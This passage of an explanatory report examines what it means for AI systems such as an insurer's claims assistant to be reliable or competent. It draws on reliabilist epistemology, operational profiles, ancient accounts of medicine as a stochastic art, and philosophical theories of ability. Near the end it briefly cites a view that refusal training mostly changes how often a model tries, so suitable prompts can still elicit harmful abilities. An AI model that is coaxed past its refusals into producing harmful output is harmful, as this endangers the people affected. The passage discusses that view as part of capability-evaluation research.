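Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which Conee and Feldman defend by elimination. Everyday categories are too broad, since a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are too numerous, because one act of seeing is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. The conversation doesn't usually settle which type is meant either. Someone who remarks that Smith knows there is a maple outside may have no type of process in mind, or may be wrong about how she found out. Choosing the type in each case to fit the verdict one already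 favours explains nothing. Conee and Feldman compare it to saying that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse.

Context sometimes makes clear which type of process a reliability claim refers to. For example, the owner of an old car might say that he has three ways to start it: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. Rolling and jump-starting usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, his listeners know he means jump-starting, because he has already named the types.

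Michael Bishop argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by citing a success rate must explain why that rate is the relevant one. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem* and describes a generality problem specific to process reliabilism. Even if Conee is right about theories of justification, Bishop's point clearly applies to the claimant and the insurer, because both reason from success rates.

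### Which figure the claimant may rely on

If the claimant knows that her claim belongs to the second-language group, she should not rely on the 99 percent figure. If the 400 people in her position each day all relied on it, they would expect 4 wrong settlements and get 80. But someone who knows only that the assistant handled a claim can reasonably use 99 percent. This suggests that people should use the success rate of the narrowest class that they know includes the case and for which somebody has measured the rate.

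The rule works in practice as long as each class has enough test data. Suppose two thirds of second-language claims are typed, with a success rate of 95 percent, and the rest are handwritten, with a rate of 50 percent. Together these give the 80 percent rate for second-language claims. A second-language claimant who wrote by hand should use 50 percent. With a repeatable assistant, the classes could be split further until each had a rate of 0 or 100 percent, but the data would run out long before that. A random test of 1,000 claims would include about 40 in a second language, and only about 13 of those would be handwritten.

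This rule makes the right figure depend on what the believer knows, so it doesn't rescue Goldman's theory, which allows a belief to be justified even if the believer cannot tell that it is. A claimant who has never heard of the 80 percent figure may be reasonable in relying on the 99 percent figure. If the insurer knew the lower figure and withheld it, the fault would be the insurer's.

### Measuring reliability over similar cases

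The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* contrasts global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, with local reliability, in situations linked to the one at hand. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that machine learning forces reliabilists to measure reliability locally. Virtually every learned system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. He cites an image classifier that recognized vehicles in their usual positions but got 97 percent of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Yet people can surely gain justified beliefs from such systems in the conditions where they work well.

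He rejects narrower types of process, such as "believing the assistant about a routine claim". Most accounts sort processes by what happens in the believer's mind, so a user who accepts every output uses the same process each time. Another account sorts them by every factor that affects success, which makes the types too narrow. A person who adds when asked to multiply gets 2 × 2 right, and that account would count "adding when both numbers are 2" as a perfectly reliable process.

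Buijsman therefore keeps the broad type, "believing what the system outputs", but restricts the cases over which he measures its reliability. The inputs must differ from the actual input only in small and plausible ways. He counts only cases where the system gave the same kind of answer or should have. Finally, the reliability must not be accidental. The system might meet this condition if its developers trained it on cases of that kind. One program that classified faces by gender was about 99 percent accurate for white men and 65.3 percent accurate for the group on which it did worst. By his method, it is reliable for a white man's face and unreliable for a face from that group.

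Suppose the claimant received a rejection. Of the 400 second-language claims that day, the assistant rejected 100, 40 of them wrongly. It also paid 20 that it should have rejected, and its other 20 failures were wrong amounts. Buijsman's range contains the 100 rejections and the 20 missed ones. The assistant was right on 60 of these 120 claims, or 50 percent, which describes how well it identifies claims to reject in her group. But she already knows her claim was rejected, so the share of rejections that were correct, 60 percent, seems more useful to her.

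Deciding what counts as similar is harder. Buijsman cites a formula that scales each feature by how much it usually varies, then adds up the differences between two inputs. A claim in a second language can match a routine one in amount, date and type of damage, so whether the two count as similar depends on how much weight the formula gives to language. He insists on fixing the range without regard to how well the system performs on it, which rules out the trick with 2 × 2. It also means the insurer cannot give language a large weight just because the assistant does badly on second-language claims. The insurer needs an independent reason, such as adjusters' experience that these claims cause misunderstandings.

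Buijsman says only that the range should be "reasonably large, but not too large", and he leaves the account of non-accidental reliability to future work. The generality problem therefore remains, now as the problem of choosing a similarity measure. The independence he insists on is still good practice, because an insurer that defines its groups of claims before seeing the test results cannot choose them to make the assistant look more reliable.

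### Evidence beyond the track record

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán asks how anyone can judge a system reliable without following its internal workings. His answer, computational reliabilism, uses "reliability indicators" that people can check from outside the algorithm. Some are technical, such as validation against real data and the past record of similar methods. Others concern scientific practice, including whether experts shaped the system and whether its outputs fit established knowledge. The rest are social and come from debates within a scientific community about how much evidence to require and which errors to tolerate.

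Durán's main example is a program that its makers trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, some 730 of them of people who were wanted or convicted. The program scored 0.954, which Durán reads as 95 percent accuracy, but the score is the chance that the program ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. When the makers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had probably found some real pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that its output justifies believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the program has no connection to any accepted theory of criminality.

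Indicators of this kind can suggest that a high score will not carry over to new conditions. Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' judgments in South Korea and Denmark. The insurer might likewise learn early of the assistant's trouble with second-language claims by asking bilingual adjusters to review it.

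Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. If the assistant passed validation on all claims but the bilingual adjusters distrusted it, his theory would not give a figure for the claimant. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that some indicators presuppose a field with settled standards, which machine learning often disrupts. For example, judges disagree about how much to rely on computed risk scores, so a court's acceptance of such a score would be weak evidence that it is reliable.

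Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a track record alone cannot justify reliance on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI systems. Many models can score equally well on a test and then behave differently in use. One classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Real data can also include so many kinds of rare event that no test covers them all, and nobody can inspect an opaque model to see which of them it will handle.

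Duede then considers how people justify trusting other things. They rely on a thermometer because of the physical process behind it, on a simulation because of the theory it implements, and on an expert because somebody can examine her reasons. He finds that none of these justifications applies to deep learning. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on it, and looks to experiments on the models themselves for a new kind of justification.

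Duede is right about extending a track record to new conditions, but his argument seems too strong for conditions like those of the test. Suppose testers draw $N$ cases at random from the same distribution as future cases, and developers have not used them to build or choose the model. The measured success rate $\hat{p}$ is then an unbiased estimate of the true rate $p$. Grote and colleagues point to a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error:

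$$\Pr(|\hat{p}-p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 claims and an error of 5 percentage points, the limit is about 1.3 percent. The inequality holds no matter how opaque the model is or how many kinds of rare claim exist, because a random sample includes rare claims about as often as they occur in use. Rare events can still be a problem if a few failures do far more harm than the rest, because counting failures gives each one the same weight.

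Developers can break the conditions of the guarantee before launch by using the test set to choose a model. Suppose the insurer tries 20 versions of the assistant on the same 1,000 claims and picks the one with the fewest failures. If every version has a true failure rate of 1 percent and fails independently of the others, then about three times in four the chosen version will have 5 failures or fewer, instead of the 10 expected for any single version. Grote and colleagues therefore warn that developers can use a test set only once, after they have chosen the model.

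### The operational profile

Engineers handle the choice of cases by stating the operational profile, or expected mix of uses, to which a reliability figure refers. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a systematic way to determine this profile and to divide development effort among functions according to their use. Briand (2010) explains in lecture slides on the method that testers list a system's operations with the probability of each, select test cases at random according to those probabilities, and run them under conditions similar to those in the field.

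Testers can take the earlier sum of failure probabilities over classes instead of single inputs. If class $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of all uses and the system fails on a share $r_j$ of that class, its reliability for a single use is

$$R = 1 - \sum_j w_j r_j .$$

For the assistant this is $1 - (0.96 \times 0.002 + 0.04 \times 0.2)$, or 99.0 percent. A test can support or refute the claim "99 percent under this profile". The insurer has specified the conditions, as the owner of the old car did when he named his ways of starting it.

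An insurer that measures each class separately can recalculate the figure for another mix of claims, as with the foreign invoices earlier. It could also test 500 claims from each class, instead of testing the classes in proportion to their shares, and weight the results by the profile. It would then learn far more about second-language claims than it would from the 40 in a proportional test.

The profile determines what the 99 percent figure means, but not which figure the claimant may rely on. The insurer could declare an accurate profile and publish the overall figure without telling her about the 80 percent. A profile that lists only operations, such as "settle a windscreen claim", has no entry for language, so somebody still has to decide which distinctions matter. This is easier than the philosophers' task of finding the single correct class, because the insurer can publish rates for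 several classes and add more as it discovers them.

### When use changes

A profile describes expected use, but actual use may come to differ from it. Buijsman recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, programs that had accurately predicted demand for products became highly inaccurate because people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Sudden purchases of garden equipment, which fraud detectors had treated as suspicious, stopped being a useful sign of fraud.

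The formula for $R$ handles such changes only if they affect the shares but not the failure rate within each class. If more second-language claims arrive but they are as hard as before, the insurer can put the new share into the formula. If a larger share of those claims are handwritten, the 80 percent figure is out of date. The formula has no share or failure rate for a kind of claim that nobody foresaw. The robustness scores described earlier measure the effect of a few such changes, one at a time, but not how often each will occur.

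The system can also change its own conditions of use, which Grote and colleagues call performativity. Suppose claimants learn that the assistant usually pays for damage described as "sudden and unforeseen", and start using the phrase whether or not it is true. The failure rate on routine claims might rise from 0.2 to 1 percent. The insurer would then have about 176 wrong settlements a day instead of 99, even though the share of each class still matched the profile. Publishing the figures could have a similar effect. Second-language claimants who heard of the 80 percent figure might run their letters through a translation program. Their claims would then pass as routine, but the failure rate on them would be unknown.

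Staff adapt as well. Suppose adjusters used to read every second-language settlement and catch half of the 80 daily failures. If they hear that the assistant is 99 percent reliable and start approving its work without reading it, wrong settlements reaching these claimants double from 40 to 80 a day, even though the assistant has not changed. Grote and colleagues therefore separate a model's accuracy from the quality of the decisions people make with it. They note that in medicine, measuring the quality of those decisions would ideally take randomized trials.

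The insurer can detect much of this by checking a random sample of current claims, but only after a delay. If it checked 100 claims a day for 30 days, it would expect about 53 failures after the claimants learned their phrase, compared with 30 before. That difference is large enough to notice, but by then the assistant would have made about 2,300 extra wrong settlements.

Foundation models pose a further difficulty because these very large models are trained on vast amounts of mostly unselected data and then applied to many different tasks. Grote and colleagues ask how anyone can estimate the performance of a model whose uses have no clear bounds, and whether testers can still find data that a model trained on most of the internet has not seen. The insurer can at least list the kinds of claim its assistant will receive, but the developer of the underlying model has no such list. A success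 rate for that model in general would therefore be as incomplete as the bare "99 percent reliable".

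## Ancient accounts of arts that can fail without fault

A failure rate counts every wrong settlement, whether or not anyone handled the claim badly. One of the insurer's adjusters might pay for a repair that never happened if the garage's forged invoice would pass every check available to her. A colleague might pay the wrong amount because he added up a genuine invoice incorrectly. Both settlements are failures, but only the colleague did his work badly. Greek and Roman writers argued about this difference for some six centuries, usually with medicine as their example.

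### The case against medicine

Their argument concerned *technê*, the Greek word for an art, craft or expertise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, the characters in Plato's dialogues apply the word to many activities, including medicine, navigation, carpentry, weaving, lyre-playing and arithmetic. Each technê has a characteristic job, which for medicine is producing health. Its practitioners can also explain what they do. In Plato's *Laws*, a free doctor tells his patients the reasons for a treatment, while a slave doctor works from experience and has no reasons to give.

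Ancient physicians could give reasons for their treatments, but their patients often died. *On the Art*, a medical treatise traditionally credited to Hippocrates, answers critics who thought that this discredited medicine. Hébrard (2019), in *L'usage de la conjecture technique chez Galien de Pergame*, lists their charges: cures come by luck, some patients recover without a physician, others die in spite of one, and physicians turn away the cases they cannot help. Hébrard adds that if nobody can explain why correct treatment sometimes fails, a layman will blame the failures on incompetence and may attribute the successes to luck. Medicine would then not be an expertise.

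### The view that experts never fail

One response is to deny that experts fail. In Plato's *Republic*, the sophist Thrasymachus claims that justice is whatever benefits the rulers and that obeying them is just. Socrates gets him to admit that rulers sometimes mistakenly pass laws that harm themselves. Obeying such a law would then be both just and unjust. Thrasymachus withdraws the admission, replying that people speak loosely when they say a doctor or an arithmetician has made a mistake. Experts, he says, do not err "unless their skill fails them, and then they cease to be skilled artists".

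Nawar (2018), in *Thrasymachus’ Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1*, finds a modest claim and a bold one in this speech. The modest claim is that a mistake is never an exercise of the skill, just as tripping is not an exercise of the ability to jump. Someone who accepts this can still call a woman a doctor while she botches an operation. The bold claim is that she no longer has her skill when she makes the mistake. In Nawar's reconstruction, anyone who tries to use a skill while they have it succeeds. He gives the example of Diana, a champion archer, who drops her arrow because somebody knocks her arm. The bold claim implies that she was not an archer at that moment.

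The bold claim makes the word "surgeon" useless to a patient. A surgeon who succeeds in 95 operations out of 100 would lose her skill five times and get it back each time, and nobody could tell on the morning of an operation whether she had it that day. Nawar points out that Socrates proposes a gentler rule in another dialogue, the *Hippias Minor*: an able person does what she wishes when she wishes, unless illness or something similar prevents her. Diana keeps her skill under this rule if a knock on the arm counts as prevention. (Modern theories of ability have inherited the question of what counts.)

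Nawar shows that others shared Thrasymachus's view. *On Places in Man*, another Hippocratic treatise, holds that medicine has already been completely discovered and hardly depends on luck. *On the Art* describes medicine's cures as free from error, so it has to explain why some patients die. It argues that a physician's work consists of diagnosing correctly and giving the right orders, and that a physician who does both has succeeded even if the patient dies. It adds that real physicians take on only diseases they can treat.

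Suppose 100 people ask such a physician for help. He turns 20 away as incurable and gives the other 80 the right orders, and 60 of them recover. He would count no failures, while the bereaved families would count 20, or 40 if they included the people he turned away. The count depends on the definition of failure, as did the insurer's count of 10, 15 or 45. A physician who defends his record this way has stopped claiming that medicine makes people well, though refusing hopeless cases may be sound medicine.

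*On Ancient Medicine*, a third treatise, gives up the claim to infallibility instead. According to Hébrard, it holds that perfect precision is very rare and praises the physician who makes only small errors. These still count as errors because they come from incomplete knowledge of the individual patient, so a physician who knew everything about bodies and treatments could always succeed.

### Causes that work for the most part

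Aristotle thought many causes in nature produce their effects "for the most part", which is less than always but more than by chance. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a physician who reasons that an even state of the body brings health and that heat produces an even state, and who therefore warms the patient. His plan could fail at two points. He might not supply the heat, or something unusual might prevent the heat from having its usual effect. If only the first were uncertain, he could restore health whenever he was able to supply heat. Because heat itself works only for the most part, he can restore health reliably but not invariably.

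Aristotle's other example is honey-water, which usually helps a patient with a fever. When it fails there is a reason, which somebody may find afterwards. But no science covers the exceptions in general, because anything that happened regularly enough to be learned would no longer be an exception. The physician therefore does not know when the remedy will fail. On Hébrard's reading, Aristotle's physician could know the whole art, choose the best treatment and still lose the patient. Aristotle says in the *Topics* that a physician has an adequate grasp of his art if he neglects none of the means available to him, even if he does not cure everyone.

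### The archer's aim and the physician's task

The Stoics came to the problem from ethics. They held that a wise person is happy whatever happens, so happiness cannot depend on things that luck can take away, such as health. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic spokesman Cato explains this with a comparison to archery, which Greenbaum (2010) quotes in full in *Arrows, Aiming and Divination*. An archer's end is to do everything he can to aim straight. He would rather hit the target than miss it, but a hit is not what he ultimately seeks. In the same way, a wise person takes proper care of her health, and the good lies in how she does it. Illness can then defeat her efforts without making her less wise or happy.

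Cato did not extend this to medicine. He compared wisdom to dancing and acting, whose end is the performance itself, and contrasted it with medicine and navigation, whose ends lie outside the performance. He was right to be careful, because if the end of medicine were only to try, Hébrard argues, no number of dead patients could count against its claim to be an expertise. But Hébrard also sees a difficulty in keeping health as the end, as Aristotle did, because an untrained person who cures somebody by luck then achieves that end.

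Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, avoided both difficulties by distinguishing an art's task from its goal. The goal of medicine is the patient's health, and its task is to do everything possible to reach that goal. A carpenter who has the right materials and tools and carries out each step correctly will end up with a house, so if there is no house, he made a mistake in carrying out the steps. A physician can complete his task and still miss the goal, because the result depends partly on chance. An amateur who heals a patient by luck is not a physician, because he has reached the goal of medicine without performing its task.

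Alexander called medicine and arts like it *stochastic*, from a Greek verb that meant to aim at a target and later also to guess. In his example, a physician reasons that patients with certain symptoms are for the most part ill from overeating, and that bloodletting for the most part cures people with that illness. The physician infers that it may cure this patient, and opens a vein.

The inference can fail even when each premise holds for the most part. If 70 percent of patients with the symptoms are ill from overeating, and bloodletting cures 70 percent of those and nobody else, it cures only 49 percent of patients with the symptoms. The treatment then fails slightly more often than it works.

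### Telling a physician from a charlatan

A charlatan can also say that he did everything possible and that chance intervened, as ancient astrologers did. Greenbaum describes how Ptolemy, who wrote on astrology as well as astronomy, compared the astrologer to the physician and attributed false predictions to factors outside the astrologer's control, such as what we would now call genetics and environment. Astrologers also blamed false predictions on their colleagues' poor skills. With these two excuses, they could explain any false prediction without faulting astrology itself.

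According to Hébrard, Alexander expected a physician who performs the task properly to reach the goal for the most part. This expectation is a safeguard in his account, because it means a long run of patient deaths counts against the physician even though a single death does not.

"For the most part" is the wrong threshold, though, because an art should be judged by whether patients do better with it than they would have done without it. If 90 out of 100 people with some minor illness recover whatever anyone does, a man who sells them coloured water succeeds for the most part. If another disease kills 95 out of 100 people without treatment, a physician whose patients survive in 30 cases out of 100 fails for the most part, even though she saves 25 people who would have died. The critics whom *On the Art* answers were already making this point when they said that some patients recover without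 a physician.

Alexander's own example, bloodletting, shows why the comparison is needed. It does nothing for most illnesses and harms many patients, but physicians practised it in good faith for centuries. A physician who opened a vein exactly as the rules prescribed had done everything that physicians of his day thought possible. The excuse from chance would clear him of carelessness, but it could not show that the rules were any good.

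Asking practitioners for their reasons is a weaker test of expertise than Plato's characters hoped. In the *Charmides*, Socrates proposes to test a physician by examining whether what he says is true and what he does is right, but only someone who already knows some medicine can check whether the physician's reasons are true. Asking for reasons would expose a slave doctor who had none to give, but not astrologers, who had elaborate rules and could explain any prediction at length.

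The Hippocratic writings suggest tests that are harder to fake. *On Ancient Medicine* argues that if there were no art of medicine, all its practitioners would be equally ignorant and chance would decide everything, whereas some are much better than others. It compares bad physicians to bad ship's pilots, who get away with their mistakes in calm weather but are exposed by a storm. Most illnesses are mild, so bad physicians look competent until they meet a serious one, and a fair comparison therefore uses the hard cases.

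A physician can also announce likely failures beforehand. The Hippocratic *Prognostic*, which the University of Oregon hosts in Francis Adams's translation, opens by advising physicians to learn to foresee how an illness will end. Its author says that nobody can cure all the sick, and that people will trust a physician who can tell what is coming. In the terms introduced for AI agents, this is discrimination. Unlike one who only makes excuses afterwards, a physician who says in advance which patients will probably die shows a knowledge of her own limits that a seller of coloured water lacks.

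Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman Empire, also asked for more than honest effort. In *The Uncertainty of Medicine*, Di Piazza (2016) explains Galen's idea of "technical conjecture", a guess that lies between exact knowledge and total ignorance. A physician bases it on carefully observed signs whose meaning she has learned. If a neighbour's barking dog keeps the patient awake, the illness may take a different course, but she could not have predicted this from any rule of medicine. She can therefore attribute a failure to chance if the dog caused it, but not if she overlooked a sign.

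### How sharp the line is

The *Introductio seu medicus*, an introductory textbook that circulated under Galen's name, sorts the arts into two classes. Carpenters, shipbuilders and architects always reach their goal, while physicians, orators, ship's captains and archers reach it only for the most part. Di Piazza remarks that the author recognizes no class in between and never explains what puts an art in one class or the other.

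Di Piazza suggests that the difference lies in measurement. Builders work with numbers and measures, so they can apply a fixed rule to a fixed quantity and get the same result every time. Plato drew a similar line in the *Philebus*, where he put carpentry among the exact arts and medicine, navigation and music among those that rely on guesswork. Galen's remarks on dosage support this. In a late handbook on bloodletting, he wrote that a physician often knows which purgative to give, and knows exactly when to give food or drink, but cannot be sure how much. He thought nothing showed the guesswork in medicine more clearly. The rule concerns the disease, but the right amount depends on the individual patient.

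If measurement is what matters, then the boundary between excusable failure and error shifts as knowledge grows. Once physicians can measure whatever determines the right dose for a particular patient, an overdose that Galen would have excused becomes an error.

But measurement cannot explain why archery is on the list. An archer who knows the exact distance may still miss, because a gust can catch the arrow after it leaves the bow, when he can no longer correct the shot. A carpenter, by contrast, can check each joint before he cuts the next one. An art may therefore be stochastic because its practitioner lacks information when she acts or because something can interfere afterwards, and both apply to medicine. Modern scholars disagree about whether archery is a stochastic art, and Greenbaum reports that the philosopher Julia Annas denies that it is.

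Carpentry looks infallible only because Alexander assumes the carpenter has good materials. A carpenter who follows every rule can still see the roof collapse if a beam is rotten inside but looks sound. Di Piazza notes that Aristotle had no separate class of stochastic arts, because he found some of this uncertainty in every technê. That seems more accurate than the textbook's two lists. The distinction works better for single tasks than for whole professions, and Galen often used it that way. He thought a physician can diagnose an inflammation after an obvious injury with practical certainty, but must guess at many illnesses that begin with no visible cause.

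### A misread image and a wrong sum

Neither the ancient writers nor these modern scholars discuss AI, so this report extends their distinction to it, starting with two wrong answers. In the first, a diagnostic model labels a cancerous mole harmless because nothing in the photograph distinguishes it from a harmless one. In the second, a language model adds 1,297 and 1,877 and returns 3,184, which is 10 too many.

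The diagnostic model resembles Alexander's physician. Suppose it receives 200 photographs of moles that look the same in every respect relevant to the diagnosis, and laboratory tests later show that 140 of the moles are harmless and 60 are cancerous. If the model has only the photographs and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, its best option is to label all 200 harmless and be wrong about 60. Nobody could do better from the same photographs except by luck, so those 60 errors are not failures of execution.

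Now suppose a worse model picks 50 of the 200 at random and labels them "cancerous". It labels the other 150 "harmless". On average, 35 of the "cancerous" labels and 45 of the "harmless" labels will be wrong. The excuse from chance covers only the 45, because "harmless" was the best answer on the evidence for all 200. The 15 correct "cancerous" labels are like the amateur's lucky cures. A list of right and wrong answers would show 80 failures without separating the 45 excusable ones from the other 35.

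The excuse also depends on what the model could have done and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Aristotle's physician uses all the means available to him, so a model that could have asked for a tissue sample and didn't has not performed its task. If a missed cancer does more than two and a third times as much harm as a false alarm, the best policy is to label all 200 moles cancerous, and the excuse then covers 140 false alarms and no missed cancers.

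This excuse does not apply to the language model. The question contains everything needed to answer it, and correct steps always lead to the correct total, so anyone who gets 3,184 has made an error somewhere. Thrasymachus mentioned the arithmetician too, and his strict view fits arithmetic much better than medicine.

A developer cannot excuse a wrong sum on the ground that the software draws each token at random. Chance excuses Alexander's physician because it comes between correct treatment and the result, whereas the random draw is part of how the model does the sum, like a tremor in a carpenter's hand. The model does get 99 sums in 100 right, which is "for the most part", but that does not make arithmetic a stochastic art, because Alexander was classifying arts and not the people who practise them. Carpentry likewise does not become a stochastic art because a clumsy carpenter builds sound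 houses only for the most part.

The modern use of "stochastic" encourages this confusion. Engineers call a system stochastic when its outputs involve randomness, whereas Alexander called an art stochastic when someone can practise it correctly and still miss the goal. A language model doing sums is often stochastic in the engineers' sense, although arithmetic is not a stochastic art. Classifying images may be a stochastic art in Alexander's sense even if a frozen classifier gives the same photograph the same label every time.

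The insurer's assistant will probably fail in both ways. Suppose 3 of its 10 wrong settlements in the test rested on forgeries that no adjuster could have detected from the file, and it misread genuine invoices in the other 7. The failure rate is still 1 percent, because all 10 settlements were wrong. A better assistant could avoid the 7 misreadings, but avoiding the other 3 errors would require better evidence, which might come from a call to the garage's supplier.

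Someone has to show that a case really was undecidable, and developers have an interest in saying it was. The case may be ambiguous only to this model. *On Ancient Medicine* holds a similar view of physicians, that one who knew more would fail less. Testers can check by giving the same material to other readers. If a panel of dermatologists correctly labels 190 of the moles in the same 200 photographs, then the photographs contained the answer and the model failed to find it.

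## Whether a system that sometimes fails can be fully competent

A model that gets 99 sums in 100 right may still be able to add, even though nothing excuses the remaining error. Thrasymachus would have denied that it can add, at least at the moment it makes the mistake. Many modern philosophers of ability would accept that it can, and their usual example is a golfer who misses a putt he is able to make.

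### Austin's putt

The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined missing a very short putt that he could have holed in the same conditions, rather than on a smoother green or a calmer day. Storrs-Fox (2023) quotes him in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*: "I am talking about conditions as they precisely were".

Austin aimed the example at a traditional account of ability, on which being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. He tried and missed, so on that account he could not hole the putt. Some philosophers accept this result and say he had only a general ability to hole putts of that kind, much as Rafael Nadal keeps his general ability to serve fast while ill in bed. Storrs-Fox agrees with Austin that Austin could have holed the putt. On this view his ability was fallible, meaning that someone who has it may fail when trying, even in normal conditions. A professional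 golfer would have a less fallible ability to hole the same putt, so a theory of ability has to include an account of what makes one ability more fallible than another.

### Measuring how fallible an ability is

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, holds that having an ability means succeeding in a large enough share of the realistic possible situations in which the agent intends to do the thing. She calls this the success view. If Austin holes the putt in 90 of 100 such situations, each with a slightly different grip or breeze, and Bennett, the professional, holes it in 99, then both can hole it, but Bennett's ability is less fallible. Austin's actual miss is one of his 10 failures. The calculation resembles a success rate over an operational profile, with possible situations in place of expected uses.

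Storrs-Fox objects that people can also fail before they try. In his example, Emma can take a red sugar ball only by trying to take one. She succeeds whenever she tries, but occasionally an error in her brain distracts her and she does not try. If this happens in 5 situations out of 100, she gets no sugar ball in those 5. On the success view, only the 95 situations in which she forms the intention count, and she fails in none of them. The view can account for someone who is wholly unable to try, such as a person with a horror of red sugar balls, because no realistic situation contains an attempt, but it cannot account for Emma's small weakness.

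Records of AI systems can omit some failures in the same way. If the claims assistant mistakes 5 claims in 100 for general enquiries and replies with the office's opening hours, a score that covers only the claims it tried to settle will omit those 5.

Storrs-Fox instead starts from a single success and asks how easily it could have gone wrong. Take all the situations close to the one in which Bennett holes the putt, and set aside those in which she misses on purpose, perhaps to cheer Austin up. The *fragility* of her success is

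$$\frac{U}{S+U},$$

where $S$ is the number of close situations in which she holes the putt and $U$ the number in which she unintentionally does not. If she holes it in 76 situations out of 100, misses on purpose in 20 and misses by accident in 4, the fragility is 4/80, or 5 percent. Emma's distracted moments count towards $U$, because she fails to take the sugar ball without meaning to. The fallibility of an ability is then the lowest fragility among the agent's realistic successes.

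Storrs-Fox chooses the lowest value because of cases like that of Austin, who can already hole a putt with an ordinary shot and learns a trick shot that rarely works. Learning it does not make him worse at holing the putt. Using the lowest value is reasonable for a golfer who decides which shot to play, but it can mislead people who rely on a system that picks its own method. Suppose a model adds numbers step by step half the time, getting 1 percent of those sums wrong, and guesses the other half, getting 40 percent wrong. Its ability to add has a fallibility of about 1 percent, but its users get a wrong sum 20.5 percent of the time.

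Storrs-Fox leaves open which situations count as realistic and which as close. This is much like the generality problem, and it means that neither his account nor Jaster's gives a number until somebody specifies the range of situations.

### Lucky successes

*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) describes a five-year-old, Susie, who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. One intuition is that when she hits it, she must have been able to hit it on that throw, because she did. Another is that she was not able to, because ability requires control, which she lacks.

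Mandelkern concludes that a lucky success shows ability, based on how people talk about the chance of having an ability. Before Susie throws, the natural answer to "What's the chance that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye?" seems to be 0.1 percent. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since everyone knows she has no control. His data are his own intuitions and an informal poll.

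He limits the claim to a particular act at a particular time, and thinks everyone will agree that one bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. The dispute matters little to buyers of AI systems, who want to know what a system can do in general.

Even a high success rate may not be enough for full competence. A person who rolls a fair die has a five-in-six chance of getting a number below six, but Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, denies that doing so exercises an ability. She also worries that small risks compound, as in the long tasks discussed earlier. A translator who rarely makes a mistake in any one sentence may still be unlikely to translate a long text without one, so a flawless translation would be mostly luck. Kikkert therefore holds that people exercise an ability only if they would also have succeeded in every situation at least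 as normal for the task as the actual one.

Requiring an ability to succeed every time under normal conditions is a very strict standard for software that draws its words at random, because an unlucky draw is as normal as a lucky one. By this standard, an assistant that handles 10,000 claims a day with a 1 percent chance of error on each would never exercise an ability to settle claims, even on the 9,900 or so it settles correctly. People might do little better, because ordinary errors in the brain can make a tennis player hit a serve slightly too hard. It seems more sensible to say that the assistant and the tennis player both have their abilities, and that the chance of error measures how fallible those abilities are.

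### Competence and the batter

The philosopher Ernest Sosa sets a more attainable standard. He treats a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries, provided one is in proper shape and a proper situation. A drunk driver is in bad shape, and a driver on an icy road is in a bad situation, but neither has lost the competence to drive. Kikkert cites John Greco's similar remark that being unable to hit fastballs in the dark or with sand in his eyes does not count against a batter's ability to hit them.

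"Reliably enough" doesn't specify a success rate, and in baseball that rate can be low. A professional batter who gets a hit in 3 of every 10 official attempts is among the best in the sport, because a skilled pitcher is trying to make him fail. But a fielder who dropped 7 of every 10 easy catches would lose his place on the team.

Competence, then, is an ability good enough to meet the standard of some practice, and that standard depends on how hard the task is, how well other people do it and how much a failure costs. (Some writers use the word more narrowly. In the Dreyfus model of skill, as Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, explain, "competent" names the third of five stages, below "proficient" and "expert".)

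### When a model counts as able

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt philosophers' accounts of ability to AI. On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of test questions whenever it "tries". These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the rule for sampling tokens.

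They allow for different conditions because failure under one prompt may reveal little about what a model can do. A man who can spot forged Ming vases still has that skill in a badly lit room, even if he makes mistakes there. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity "competence" and what someone does on a given occasion "performance". Competence in this sense need not meet the standard of any practice. Harding and Sharadin complain that AI testers regularly confuse competence with performance.

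In their sense, a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model need not want anything. They propose testing whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add if its answer changes when 24 replaces 23 but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model whose user has told it to answer 57 to every question fails this test, although 57 is correct.

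Testers discard the outputs in which the model did not attempt the task and calculate the success rate on the rest. This removes accidental successes, such as those of a model that has memorized a benchmark's answers. It also distinguishes a model that can't do the task from one that refuses to. Harding and Sharadin think that when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they mostly change how often it tries, so the right prompt can still bring out the harmful ability.

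They do not say how reliable a model must be. They note that the threshold depends on the capability, and that a single situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. The threshold for settling claims has to come from the standards of insurance, as the batter's came from the standards of baseball.

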